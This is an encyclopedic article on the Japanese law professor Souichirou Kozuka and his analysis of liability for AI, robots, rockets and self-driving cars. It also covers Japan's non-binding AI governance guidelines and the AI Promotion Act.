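# Soichiro Kozuka on AI, robots and liability in Japanese law

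## Who Kozuka is and the liability rules he starts from

Souichirou Kozuka (小塚荘一郎, also romanised Soichiro) is a professor of law at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. He writes on who should pay when an AI system or an autonomous machine causes harm, and on Japan's preference for governing new technology through non-binding guidelines. He has also taken part in that kind of policy-making, chairing a group on social rules for self-driving cars in 2023 and 2024 at the Digital Agency, the government body for digital policy.

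Kozuka came to AI from commercial law. Steffek and Sumida (2025), in *Corporate Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation in which he took part, introduce him as a University of Tokyo law graduate who taught at Chiba University and Sophia University before Gakushuin. His entry in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants (*小塚 荘一郎*), lists him as an associate professor at Sophia by 1998, a professor there from 2005, and at Gakushuin from 2010. His grants are mostly for work on company boards, international finance, insurance contracts and the harmonisation of private law between countries. *Souichirou Kozuka*, a short biography in the satellite-navigation magazine Inside GNSS, also mentions a Tokyo doctorate, lists maritime, air and space law among his fields, and describes him as a correspondent of UNIDROIT, the intergovernmental institute in Rome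 that drafts common rules of private law.

Kozuka came to both liability and AI through his work on space. While still at Sophia, Kozuka (2008) asked whether Japan needed special liability rules for space activities, and pointed out that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) has purposes beyond compensation. From 2019 to 2022 he led a project, recorded by KAKEN, on the use of AI in the satellite-data industry, for which he planned to interview engineers and businesses as well as lawyers. In *Data law aspects of commercial satellite remote sensing*, Kozuka and Terada (2020) described how companies in that industry had stopped selling images and now supplied data, which customers combined with data from elsewhere and analysed.

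### The Age of AI and the Law

Iwanami published his book *AIの時代と法* ("The Age of AI and the Law") in November 2019. Sumida reports that many students at her conversation series became interested in legal innovation after reading it. Three months after the book came out, in *デジタル時代と法制度の姿* ("The Digital Age and the Shape of the Legal System"), Kozuka (2020) told a working group of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council that three changes were under way: from goods to services, from property to information, and from law to code.

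The law is fairly clear when somebody buys a thing. The contract is a sale, one of the classic types, and product liability applies if the thing causes an accident. The law is less clear for services, because Japan has no statute on liability for defective services and a "defect" in a service is hard to define. AI adds a further difficulty because a professional often stands between the system and the person it affects. Kozuka gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI diagnostic device. The patient sees the doctor as the expert, but the doctor may not be an expert in AI.

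Ownership raises similar problems. A person can own a device outright and still not get the history of the service that ran on it for the previous owner, even though the service depends on such data. Kozuka did not think that giving control to the "data subject", the person the data are about, fully settled who owns the data. Televisions and cars collect data from whole families, and if the members disagree about sharing them, it is unclear whose refusal counts. It is also unclear what protects family members from each other, for example when the car's record shows where the father has been.

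Kozuka described the move from law to code with the phrase "code is law", which the American law professor Lawrence Lessig made famous. It means that technical design can settle what people may do, whatever the statute says. In Japan, the limits on copying digital television recordings, known as "copy once" and "dubbing 10", overrode copyright law in this way. Kozuka worried that code could cut back constitutional or statutory rights, that a company's engineers would make rules in place of a legislature, and that people might be unable to challenge the code in court. As a commercial lawyer, he also asked whether this differs from the customs that merchants have always made for themselves.

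He concluded that updating each old rule would not be enough, and that lawyers had to ask again what law is for. In the conversation with Steffek and Sumida, he makes the related complaint that lawyers who draft rules for digital commerce usually aim at "functional equivalence", which means letting people do electronically what they used to do on paper. This made him doubt that the technology was changing society much, and he suggested that lawyers may tend to side with the old order.

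The talk persuasively identifies a gap in the law on harm from services that have no "defect" in the usual sense, but it does not propose a rule to fill it.

Kozuka also co-edited *AI to Shakai to Ho* (2020) ("AI, Society and Law") with the legal scholars George Shishido and Takehiro Ooya and the computer scientist Ichiro Sato. It collects roundtables in which the four editors questioned guests who worked on AI. A law journal, the *Quarterly Jurist*, ran the roundtables over two years from spring 2018. Shishido writes in a description of the book that AI affects every area of law, from criminal law to labour law, and that society must keep values such as freedom and fairness so long as AI remains a human "tool".

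### What a victim has to prove

The basic rule of Japanese tort law is fault liability. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights or legally protected interests must compensate the resulting damage. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would have to show that a particular person or company was careless, for example by sending the robot out with a worn brake, and that the carelessness caused the injury. If everyone took proper care, nobody has to compensate the pedestrian under this rule.

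Under a 1994 product liability statute, the pedestrian can claim from the robot's manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a product of its kind should ordinarily provide. (Whether software on its own counts as a product is a separate dispute.) A robot can injure somebody without being defective, in which case this claim also fails.

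Victims have to prove the least under strict liability. If a statute made the robot's operator strictly liable, the pedestrian would need to show only the injury and that the operation of the robot caused it. The operator would have to pay damages even if it had been careful.

Kozuka (2017), in *Strict Liability and State Indemnification under Japanese Law*, defines strict liability as liability that rests on the occurrence of damage alone. This excludes product liability, which lawyers often call "strict" because it does not require negligence. Under Kozuka's definition, Japan has very little strict liability.

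### Strict liability in Japan

A legislature might adopt strict liability to protect victims, but Kozuka is more interested in how it helps a technology gain public acceptance. People are more willing to accept a dangerous machine if they know that someone will compensate them if it injures them. Kozuka (2018), in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, writes that some European countries occasionally used strict liability to win the public's consent in this way. Japan rarely did so, although its private law owes much to Germany's. Major European countries have strict liability for railways, air transport or energy production, whereas Japan left all of these to Article 709, except nuclear power.

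The exceptions, as he lists them across the two articles, are these:

| Activity | Harm under the special rule | Purpose, on Kozuka's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining (1939) and coal washing (1958) | Any damage | Making a hazardous but useful activity acceptable |
| Cars (1955; close to strict liability) | Death and injury | The same |
| Nuclear power (1961) | Any nuclear damage | The same |
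| Air pollution (1968) and water pollution (1970) | Death and injury | Helping victims and discouraging polluters |
| Rockets and satellites (2016) | Death, injury and property damage, on the ground or to aircraft in flight | Following the space treaties, with state support to help the industry compete |

The pollution statutes had a different purpose from the earlier ones. Pollution damage was already widespread, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, wanted victims to get compensation easily, not to make pollution acceptable. It even struck out a provision that would have let courts consider the victim's own contribution to the harm.

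The Space Activities Act also does not mention the victim's behaviour. Kozuka thinks its drafters probably had the pollution debates in mind, and that this choice fits space activities badly. People living near a factory can do little about the air, but pilots and sailors can read a warning and stay out of the area where rocket parts may fall. If they ignore it, he suggests, courts might still reduce their compensation under the Civil Code's general rule on contributory negligence.

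Japan has few strict liability statutes, but its car statute complicates the claim that it rarely adopted such rules. The 2018 article names only mining and nuclear power as the rare exceptions. The 2017 article puts the car statute in the same group and describes the whole group as the same development that other countries had seen since the late nineteenth century. Kozuka also counts the Space Activities Act as the sixth law of its kind. That count works only if he leaves out one of the six earlier laws, presumably the car statute, which he calls only "something close to strict liability". Japan therefore adopted a rule near to the European pattern in 1955 for one of the most familiar dangerous machines. This matters for any argument that strict liability for new machines would be foreign to Japanese law.

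### Who pays for a nuclear accident, and who for a falling rocket

A party held strictly liable may not have the money to pay. The nuclear and space statutes both address this problem. The drafters of the space law used the nuclear law as their model, but the state's promise is very different in the two laws.

The 1961 nuclear act makes only the plant's operator liable, so victims cannot sue the company that supplied the reactor. This arrangement is known as channelling. The operator must insure itself up to a set amount, and the government may agree to cover risks that the policy excludes. If the damage exceeds the insured amount, the operator still owes the rest, and the act provides only that the government will give "assistance" as necessary. The operator is not liable if an extraordinarily huge natural disaster or social unrest caused the damage.

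The meaning of "assistance" was unclear for decades. Then in 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Even that disaster did not trigger the exemption, so TEPCO was liable. The insured amount was 120 billion yen, about 1.5 per cent of the damage, which Kozuka gives as an estimated 8 trillion yen or more. Besides physical harm, compensation covered the fall in land prices and the income that farmers lost when consumers avoided produce from Fukushima.

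The government refused to pay the difference out of its budget. It set up a corporation to compensate victims on TEPCO's behalf, funded by annual contributions from the power companies, including TEPCO, and by Treasury bonds that the corporation can cash when it needs money. The corporation must then pay levies to the state until they equal the value of the bonds it has cashed. Kozuka describes this as a long-term loan that looks like a grant. The power industry eventually pays, though full repayment may take a very long time.

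The space scheme is far more favourable to its industry. A company that launches a rocket is strictly liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Liability is again channelled, so component makers and satellite owners do not face claims. The launch company must buy insurance up to an amount fixed by the government. Behind the Black's blog post *Japan passes its own commercial space law* reports that this amount depends on the maximum probable loss for the type of rocket and its payload. The state may then sign a contract to cover losses above the insured amount and losses that the insurance excludes. Greenberg Traurig's *Japanese Government Plans to Amend Space Activities Act Part 1*, a law firm's guide, identifies the excluded losses as those from terrorism, war or riot.

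The state's promise also has a ceiling, and the launch company would owe anything above it. The amounts had not been set when Kozuka wrote in 2017, but he expected the government to set them high enough that the company would be very unlikely to owe anything. In practice, the insurer would then pay first, the state would pay the rest, and the company would lose only its premiums. But the state does not have to sign such an agreement, and Kozuka thought it might hesitate to do so for a new company with no track record. That company would then owe everything above its insurance cover.

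None of this support covers satellites that have separated correctly from the rocket. Their operators are strictly liable for damage on the ground, but without channelling or a state indemnity. The ordinary fault rule applies to collisions in orbit.

Kozuka calls the space indemnity "in fact subsidy" and argues that rocket companies got it, when power companies did not, because of foreign competition. In 1988 the United States began to indemnify its launch companies for damage above their insurance, because the French government was already backing their European rivals. France wrote its own version into law in 2008. Japan wanted a share of the commercial launch market and had to offer similar terms. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked for a space strategy in 2014, and the act followed in 2016. Japanese power companies sold to local markets and had no foreign rivals to match.

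The sequence of events supports Kozuka's explanation, and he knew the field firsthand. In *宇宙ビジネス法研究プロジェクトと宇宙法研究コミュニティ*, a talk on space-law research, Kozuka (2019) lists himself as a member of a subcommittee on space legislation. But he offers the explanation as an inference ("may be the reason"), and another explanation fits the same facts. A government can afford to be generous about rocket debris because the likely bill is small, whereas an open-ended promise to the nuclear industry could have cost it trillions of yen. The two explanations are compatible, since the low expected cost may have made it politically easy to compete.

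Supporting the launch industry remains a policy goal. The government approved a bill on 27 March 2026 to extend the Space Activities Act to reusable rockets, servicing in orbit and return from space, according to Mondaq's *Japan Shifts to Next-Generation Space Transportation Regulation With Space Activities Act Amendment*.

In his 2018 article, Kozuka found it "not surprising" that Japan's early proposed norms for AI contained no strict liability rule, because the country had seldom used such rules to prepare for the introduction of a technology. He was arguing from past practice, and Japan recently departed from that practice in the Space Activities Act, when political leaders wanted to help the space industry.

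## Japan's AI guidelines: why they are not binding and how companies should use them

In July 2017 the Conference toward AI Network Society, a committee at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions. Kozuka's 2018 article on Japan's response to new technologies is mainly about this draft. Kozuka traces the Conference back to a study group of early 2015, which had twelve members and no lawyers. A body of forty-seven, including a few lawyers, followed in 2016. The Conference began work that October, and one of its sub-groups discussed the draft between November 2016 and May 2017. According to the ministry's record of its meetings, the sub-group started from eight principles.

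The published draft has nine principles: collaboration (making systems work together), transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Comments explain each one. Under controllability, for instance, developers should test a system before anyone relies on it, and consider human supervision or a way to shut it down. Transparency is hardest for systems that keep learning after the developer finishes the initial code. Kozuka reads the draft as requiring developers to make it possible to check afterwards how such a system learned to do harm.

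Kozuka did not help write the draft. He is not on the Conference's 2017 member list, although two of his later co-editors, Shishido and Ooya, sat on the drafting sub-group with executives from Google, Microsoft, IBM and large Japanese technology companies. He is on the list attached to the Conference's 2018 report, which his article cites, so he had probably joined by the time he finished his analysis. He was still a member in March 2025 but not in September 2025. As of August 2026, he belonged to the Conference's AI Governance Study Group.

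### Self-regulation that the state organised

No company has to follow the 2017 draft, which describes itself as "non-binding soft law". Other AI principles of the time had no legal force either, including the best known, the Asilomar principles published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. But academics and industry leaders wrote the Asilomar principles privately, whereas a ministry organised the drafting of the Japanese text. Kozuka therefore calls the Japanese draft state-induced self-regulation, by which he means rules that an industry follows voluntarily but that the government prompted or organised.

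Kozuka had found three uses of this method in Japan. Sometimes a statute gives an industry body the power to work out detailed rules, sometimes an industry commits itself to one reading of an existing statute, and sometimes voluntary rules fill a gap because no statute exists yet, as was the case with AI. The draft does not explain why a binding law would be unsuitable, but it mentions how fast AI is developing. Kozuka infers that the drafters feared early regulation would stifle AI but still wanted the public to trust it. Japan had rarely used strict liability for that purpose.

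The draft also does not address liability. It recommends that developers test their systems in advance, but does not specify whether a developer who skips the tests is liable for an accident. Kozuka thinks the drafters left this out on purpose, to avoid influencing the legal standards for liability. The draft does not cover enforcement either. Developers should protect safety, security and privacy "by design", meaning through the technical construction of the system, but the draft sets no consequence if they don't.

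Kozuka's sharpest criticism is of the draft's emphasis on explanation. Suppose a developer tells a hospital exactly how a diagnostic system works, and the system then misses a tumour. If the developer's only duty was to explain, the hospital has accepted the risk and must bear the result. Kozuka suspects the draft could lead readers to this conclusion, "probably with good intentions". He rejects it because accountability can also mean answering for what a system does, however well somebody has explained it. The Japanese wording may add to the confusion, because where the English version has "explainability", the Japanese has *setsumei sekinin*, which people usually understand as "accountability".

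If the draft settles nothing about liability, it is unclear why the ministry organised it rather than leaving industry to write its own principles. Because every principle is addressed to developers, Kozuka suggests that the purpose may have been to give them a safe harbour. Following the guidelines might not exempt a developer from liability, but it could help show that the developer had no bad motive.

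This is the most speculative step in his analysis. Guidelines on research and development would address developers regardless of purpose. Compliance would also be hard to prove, because several of the principles are only that developers should "pay attention to" something.

The safe harbour could also work against some developers. To decide whether a developer was negligent under Article 709, a court needs some idea of what a careful developer does, and it could get this from ministry guidelines that recommend testing in advance. A developer who skipped the tests would then be more likely to be found negligent than one who ran them, even though the guidelines are not binding. The transparency principle might also help victims, who would need evidence such as records of how a system learned.

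### An informal forum and a foreign audience

Proposals for law reform in Japan normally go through a formal council, or at least a study group set up by a ministry official. The Conference, run by the ministry's policy research institute, was less formal than either. Kozuka thinks this informality shaped the draft, which starts from the ideal of a "Wisdom Network Society", where people live in harmony with AI networks and share data and knowledge freely and safely. He found this too abstract, and maybe too idealistic, for a policy goal, but it convinced him that the guidelines were more than a compromise between interested parties. The informal setting also let the Conference discuss self-driving cars and medical AI, which are the responsibility of other ministries.

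That breadth caused friction, because other parts of government had their own groups on cars and medicine, and the Cabinet had already adopted a different vision, "Society 5.0". In April 2018 the Cabinet Office set up a group to write AI principles for the whole government, using the Conference's draft as one of its materials. Kozuka wondered whether the draft's commitment to the values of civil society would survive. The new group's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI came out in March 2019. Takuya Izumi, an official at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry who spoke alongside Kozuka in Steffek and Sumida's conversation, lists human dignity as the first of their three basic principles, so at least that value survived.

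Kozuka found no trace in the draft of the love of robots often attributed to the Japanese, though he leaves open whether it exists. He explains that the drafters hoped to lead an international debate, in which an emphasis on Japanese culture would have been useless or even a hindrance. Sanae Takaichi, then the internal affairs minister and now prime minister, had presented an early version to the G7 countries in April 2016 and proposed that a body such as the OECD discuss it. The OECD held a symposium on AI policy with the ministry in October 2017. Kozuka considers Japan's initiative exceptional because the country had usually been reactive when others tried to unify their laws. A safe harbour for developers also needs to be international, since people use networked AI systems across borders.

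### Where Japan and the European Union parted

Kozuka compared the Japanese and European initiatives in a 2019 journal article and asked whether the world needed to harmonise them. He returned to the comparison in *Corporate governance for the responsible use of AI* (Kozuka, 2022), a blog post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. He first notes that the EU's ethics guidelines and Japan's principles both call for "human-centred" AI, which people use as a tool and which does not control them. The OECD then adopted similar principles.

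The EU then decided that voluntary commitments needed the support of binding law and proposed the regulation that became its AI Act in 2024. Japan instead concentrated on getting companies to apply the principles, by publishing implementation guidelines and helping companies share good practice. Singapore took a similar approach with its Model AI Governance Framework.

Kozuka's post focuses on what Japan's approach requires of a company's top managers, and does not argue that the approach is better. Managers have to decide matters that a statute would otherwise settle, such as how much to leave to the AI. Singapore's framework offers three options: a person makes every final decision, the AI decides alone, or the AI decides while a person watches and can step in. The choice should depend on how likely the AI is to make a wrong decision and how severe the harm would be.

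Managers must also decide how much of the system's reasoning to explain. Kozuka admits that a full explanation would defeat the purpose of using AI, because the company would have to make a huge number of parameters readable. He recommends that each company adapt the general principles to its own business and, in riskier cases, check how its suppliers collected and prepared their training data.

The 2017 draft was addressed to developers. By 2022, Kozuka was placing the duties to explain and to answer for the results on the company that uses the system. This partly answers his own criticism of the draft. A patient or job applicant deals with the hospital or employer and is unlikely to know who wrote the software.

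### Misora Hibari and the missing decision-maker

In the conversation with Steffek and Sumida, apparently held in January 2021, Kozuka used a television programme to show how a company can fail to make such decisions. Misora Hibari was one of Japan's greatest pop stars from the 1950s to the 1980s. For the thirtieth anniversary of her death in 1989, a project used AI to create a new song in her style. The public broadcaster NHK showed the project in a 2019 programme, and "AI Misora Hibari" also appeared in its New Year's Eve music show. A famous artist called the broadcast blasphemy.

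NHK had consulted many people, including members of her fan club, her son, and Yasushi Akimoto, a lyricist who had written for her and wrote the new song's lyrics. They listened at several stages and commented on how much it sounded like her. According to the reports Kozuka cites, all of them approved the final version. He was still concerned that "if everyone decides together, then no one really took responsibility".

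Kozuka's details partly support him. The comments he quotes were about whether the song sounded like Misora Hibari, but the artist objected to broadcasting it at all, and nothing in Kozuka's account shows that anybody had the job of deciding whether to broadcast it. Still, he goes too far when he concludes that there was no proper governance. He says he is curious about who had the final say, so he did not know, and somebody at NHK presumably approved the broadcast. It was also reasonable to ask her son, since an organisation can consult widely and still name one person who decides.

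Another part of the same talk helps explain why Kozuka suspected a gap. Japanese companies conclude contracts with a seal that nominally belongs to the chief executive, but senior employees borrow it and stamp contracts in the chief executive's place. The Companies Act allows a company to give a manager authority over a defined range of contracts, but Kozuka says companies do not use this rule, because Japanese employment rarely defines what each job includes. In such companies, a group could approve an AI product without anyone having clear authority over the decision.

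### Customers, contracts and programmers

Kozuka used the work of the economist Albert Hirschman to explain how AI principles could take effect. Hirschman described three responses open to the members of a group: exit, voice and loyalty. In Kozuka's version, exit means that people stop buying an AI product they find inappropriate, until it disappears from the market. Voice means saying openly that something is wrong, as the artist did about Misora Hibari. Loyalty means following a decision made elsewhere, as companies do when they comply with a statute. (Hirschman himself used loyalty for the attachment that makes people reluctant to leave.)

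Japan's AI principles go beyond the law, so companies can choose whether to adopt them. Kozuka proposed that companies adopt the principles as part of their corporate governance and tell customers about it, in the hope that customers would pay slightly more for a product that respects them. He compared this with company law in Britain and France, which already requires directors to consider matters such as conditions close to slavery at their suppliers.

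The plan depends on customers being able to tell which products respect the principles. Kozuka gives a reason to doubt that they can in a blog post, where he writes that consumers cannot be sure a provider has not manipulated a decision supposedly made by AI.

The people at risk may not be customers either. Kozuka described a dictator who buys a facial recognition system to identify members of an ethnic group, when a student asked him about AI that ignores social values. He said companies must refuse such work. But their customers would give them no reason to, because the dictator would be satisfied with the system and the victims could not boycott a company they never bought from.

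Kozuka's more practical proposal is that when a large company hires a small AI firm to write an algorithm, the supply contract should require the small firm to follow the AI principles. The large company could then inspect the firm's premises and end the contract if the firm broke the principles. This would turn non-binding guidelines into a contractual duty that the small firm owes the large company. Kozuka expected this to change how Japanese companies draft contracts.

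Writing the guidelines into a supplier's contract works best when the buyer is the stronger party. A company that buys access to a model from one of the largest AI developers can hardly insist on inspecting the developer's offices. The contract would also have to replace phrases such as "pay attention to" with duties specific enough to make a breach clear. The economy ministry has since produced a checklist for contracts on using and developing AI, which appears next to the government's business guidelines in a ministry presentation of July 2025.

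Felix Steffek, a law professor at Cambridge, raised a different problem in his reply. The programmers who build AI systems, unlike lawyers, are not used to reading ethical guidelines, so he wanted guidelines designed for them. That unfamiliarity is a serious problem for principles that developers are supposed to carry out "by design".

Izumi said in his talk that his ministry preferred guidance on what each part of a company should do, from the technology department to senior management, over guidance that only explains each principle. He also mentioned possible rewards for companies that comply, such as a few extra points when they bid for government contracts.

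### The AI Promotion Act and the current guidelines

The most obvious objection to soft law is that companies can ignore it. *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* (Larsson 2020) discusses the distinction between hard and soft law for AI alongside an older one between law in books and law in action. Judged as law in action, guidelines succeed if they change how companies behave. Kozuka's 2018 article does not measure this, and at its end leaves open whether the Japanese initiative will succeed.

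Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes a draft code that asked generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data but did not legally require it. After the government adopted the code, Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that there was public scepticism about the code because it was not binding.

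Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, does not answer this objection. According to *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI Legislation"), a newsletter by the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026), the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and in substance only Article 7 is addressed to companies. The newsletter still warns companies not to conclude that they can do nothing. Under Article 13 of the Act, the government issued guidelines in December 2025 that work together with the more detailed AI Guidelines for Business. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* also calls the label "hands-off" a misunderstanding of a flexible system.

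The Act fits Kozuka's account of Japanese policy well, because even when parliament legislated, it left the detailed rules to guidelines. The internal affairs ministry's 2026 white paper gives the reason he had inferred eight years earlier, which is that AI changes quickly and the government does not want to hold back innovation. But AI no longer fits neatly into his group of fields where voluntary rules exist because there is no statute. The guidelines are still voluntary, but some are now backed by a statute.

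The internal affairs and economy ministries first published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) calls them a "living document", with version 1.2 published on 31 March 2026. They differ from the 2017 draft in two ways that matter for Kozuka's and Steffek's criticisms. First, they set out separate guidance for AI developers, providers and business users, so explaining the system to the user is no longer enough. Second, the ministries have been working on a handbook and a chatbot to help companies apply the guidelines, which might reach people who would not read a long policy document.

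Kozuka's own influence on these guidelines is hard to judge. According to a ministry paper of March 2026, the Study Group he belongs to does the main work on the internal affairs ministry's side, and the Conference then approves the updates. The minutes of the Study Group's February 2026 meeting, held six weeks before version 1.2 came out, do not list him among the members present.

The next version of the guidelines is due in March 2027. *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the Study Group began discussing it on 30 October. The proposals cover robots and AI agents (systems that act on their own). They include giving them as few permissions as possible and stopping them when something goes wrong.

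A separate working group is reviewing the list of AI risks in the guidelines. It kept its secretariat's papers private at its first three meetings, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026), on the same site. By contrast, the Conference put its meeting papers and minutes online while writing the 2017 draft. Openness matters more for guidelines than for statutes because parliament does not debate guidelines.

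Japan may soon give up the least demanding feature of its approach, the lack of penalties. The cabinet's AI plan of July 2026 promised constant review of the rules, including the Act. On 27 November, Nippon.com published *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Penalties would be a clear change from the policy Kozuka described in 2018, but they would not prove his analysis wrong, because he explained why Japan had chosen soft law for a new technology and did not claim that it would keep to that choice.

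## Self-driving cars: who pays when there is no driver

Japan's AI guidelines leave liability to the general law. Road accidents that injure or kill people fall under a separate rule in the 1955 car statute. Lawyers in Japan disagree about whether that rule still makes sense when nobody is driving.

The Digital Agency group that Kozuka chaired considered this question from December 2023 to May 2024, along with the criminal and administrative rules for self-driving cars. Its report, published on 31 May 2024, gives the group's conclusions. Kozuka's own views are recorded in the minutes of the group's six meetings.

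### The 1955 rule

As the law stood in 2024, Article 3 of the Automobile Liability Security Act made a car's operator liable when the running of the car killed or injured someone. The operator is whoever controls and benefits from the running of the car. This is usually the owner, who may not be the person driving. To avoid paying, the operator must prove all of the following:

- it and the driver took proper care;
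- the victim or a third party was at fault;
- the car had no structural defect or malfunction.

Operators hardly ever manage this, according to Takahashi, a lawyer in the group. An injured person therefore does not need to prove negligence or a defect.

Operators must also carry compulsory insurance, which pays up to 30 million yen for a death. Goto, a law professor in the group, said at its fourth meeting that about 75 per cent of operators also have voluntary liability insurance, or 88.7 per cent including mutual-aid schemes, and that 99.6 per cent of voluntary policies have no upper limit for injuries. These figures are in the Digital Agency's minutes of the meeting, *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第4回)議事録* (2024).

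An insurer that has paid a victim can claim the money back from another party responsible for the accident, which lawyers call recourse. If the car was defective, the insurer can claim from the carmaker under product liability law, but it has to prove the defect. When nobody can establish whether there was a defect, the operator has to pay the victim and its insurer cannot recover the money from the carmaker.

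In March 2018, a transport ministry study group concluded that Japan should keep operator liability for cars up to Level 4 and continue to examine how insurers could recover payouts from carmakers. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular area, and no human has to take over. Goto thought the ministry chose this scheme because it compensated victims fastest.

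The scheme fits a robotaxi company fairly well. Since 2023, a company has been able to get a permit to run Level 4 services if it appoints someone to watch over the cars and respond to accidents, so it still has some control. It is harder to see what control a private owner would have over a Level 5 car, which would drive itself everywhere.

### One accident and two victims

Suppose a company runs a Level 4 taxi and has maintained and updated it as the maker instructed. The taxi swerves for no apparent reason, hits a pedestrian and crashes into a shop. The pedestrian's losses are 20 million yen and the shopkeeper's are 3 million.

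The pedestrian claims from the taxi company under Article 3. The company can prove that it was careful but not that the pedestrian or anyone else was at fault, so it is liable whatever experts later discover about the software. The compulsory insurance pays for injuries up to its limit, and the voluntary insurance pays the rest.

Article 3 does not cover property, so the shopkeeper has to prove either that the taxi company was negligent or that the taxi was defective. The company did nothing wrong, and there was no driver who might have looked away. The shopkeeper therefore has to prove a defect, but the maker holds most of the evidence. If the shopkeeper has to pay 8 million yen for an expert analysis, suing over 3 million yen would lose money even if the shopkeeper were certain to win.

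The shopkeeper may still get paid if someone has bought the right insurance. Goto expected fire insurance to cover most damaged buildings. Yokota, who represented the insurance industry, said that some motor policies now pay victims even when the policyholder is not legally liable.

The taxi company's insurer has paid out 20 million yen. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of proving a defect, its claim against the maker is worth 6 million yen, which is less than the cost of the analysis, so it would be rational for the insurer to drop the claim. The maker then pays nothing for an accident that its software may have caused, and has less reason to fix the software. Inatani, a legal scholar in the group, raised this problem at the fifth meeting, whose minutes the agency published as *第5回議事録* (2024). The problem should be worst while there are few self-driving cars, because an insurer facing fifty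 similar accidents could use one analysis for all of them.

Hatano, who represented the carmakers' association, thought the difficulty was exaggerated. Unlike ordinary cars, self-driving cars must by law record data about how the system was operating, and owners can ask for the data. A Honda engineer told the group that the company's Level 3 car (which drives itself but may ask the driver to take over) records when the system was on and when it asked the driver to act. It also stores video of the surroundings, though Honda does not guarantee the video will survive.

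Such records would help the insurer show what the taxi did, but might not show why it swerved or prove that an ordinarily safe taxi would have behaved differently. Inatani also feared that a maker could manipulate data in ways that are hard to detect, as Volkswagen did in its emissions tests.

### Three options for civil liability

At the fourth meeting, on 29 March 2024, Goto presented three options. He judged each by how well it would prevent accidents and compensate victims, and did not choose between them. The Digital Agency's *第5回事務局資料* (2024), a set of slides for the next meeting, summarises his assessment:

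| Option | Makers' incentive to improve safety | Compensation for injured people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makers are liable unless they prove that the car had no defect; operators are liable only for negligence, or not at all | Strongest, because makers have the most control over safety | Similar to now, but makers may be better than operators at proving there was no defect |
| Neither is liable if the car met set standards; a fund financed by makers compensates victims | Depends on how good the regulation is | Possibly lower, because such funds usually cap payments |
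| Operators remain liable; insurers get more effective recourse against makers | Depends on whether recourse works | Same as now |

The first option would solve the problem of the abandoned recourse claim, since the maker would lose if the cause stayed unknown. But Yokota said victims might have to wait for a decision about the defect and would lose the help that motor insurers give in settling claims. Sato, a former official who had worked on the 2018 report, added that some carmakers have no product liability insurance and might fight claims to the end. Inatani replied that effective accident investigations would reduce these delays. He was even open to holding makers strictly liable for accidents.

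The fund was the least popular option. Goto compared it with Japan's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which he recalled paying about 40 million yen for a death, whereas most motor policies have no limit. Takahashi asked why a public scheme should fully compensate victims of self-driving cars when victims of natural disasters do not get full compensation. That objection is weaker if manufacturers pay for the fund, but Takahashi also expected a fund to pay only token amounts.

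Harada, a scholar of administrative law, suggested a fund that might avoid some of these problems. Car users, makers and the state would contribute, and each maker's contribution would depend on an independent rating of its cars' safety. Payments to victims would stay at their present level. He admitted that such a large scheme was unlikely to happen.

Critics of the third option usually say it is unfair to sue owners over something they could not control. Goto answered that an insured owner pays only the premiums, which could fall a lot if self-driving cars have fewer accidents. Early evidence suggested that they do. In 2023 figures cited in the group's report, driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, had no injury claims per million miles, compared with 1.11 for human drivers, and 0.78 property damage claims, compared with 3.26. The remaining claims were therefore all for property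 damage, which Article 3 does not cover.

Ochiai, another member, worried that if courts say a passive owner "controls" a self-driving car, they may stretch the idea of control in other AI cases too.

### Kozuka's own view

At the end of that discussion, Kozuka said the most important question was whose behaviour the liability rules would change. He wanted rules that gave makers a strong reason to prevent accidents. Operator liability had made sense because operators could do something to reduce accidents, even when they were not driving. This might still be true of a robotaxi company, but he doubted whether it was useful to hold the owner of a Level 5 car liable for an accident that happened before they knew what to do. He also valued insurers' experience in helping victims, and pointed out that the choice of rule could discourage people from buying self-driving cars.

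Most of this seems to favour the first option. But at the fifth meeting, on 26 April, Kozuka argued against a broad shift in the burden of proof. He briefly stepped down as chair to do so, because no other specialist in civil liability was there. He said the court system could not work if makers and others had to prove everything about fault after an accident. He thought the legal burden would probably have to stay with the claimant, and that reforms should make evidence easier to obtain. He also thought the 2018 scheme would do for now, but that Japan should reconsider operator liability in the longer term.

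His argument works against a rule that makes the maker explain the whole accident. It is weaker against Goto's first option, which would require the maker to prove only that the car had no defect. Article 3 already requires operators to prove that, along with two other things, and Japanese courts have applied the article for decades.

Takahashi defended Article 3 at the last meeting, on 23 May. He argued that anyone can be hit by a car and about half the population can drive one, so everyone pays premiums and nobody has to argue about proof. He said victims would be afraid to walk outside if they had to prove fault again, and he strongly opposed any review of Level 5 cars that might lead to this. According to *第6回議事録* (2024), the minutes of that meeting, Kozuka replied that the ministry had endorsed operator liability only up to Level 4 and "for the time being", so he read the draft report's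 call for further study as neutral.

The final report chose none of the three options. It expected robotaxis to arrive in early 2026 and asked the government to settle before then how operator liability applies to Levels 3 and 4, and to consider privately owned Level 5 cars later. It left the idea of a fund for academics to study further. It also called for a review of compensation for property damage, which might help the shopkeeper.

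### Safety standards and their weight in court

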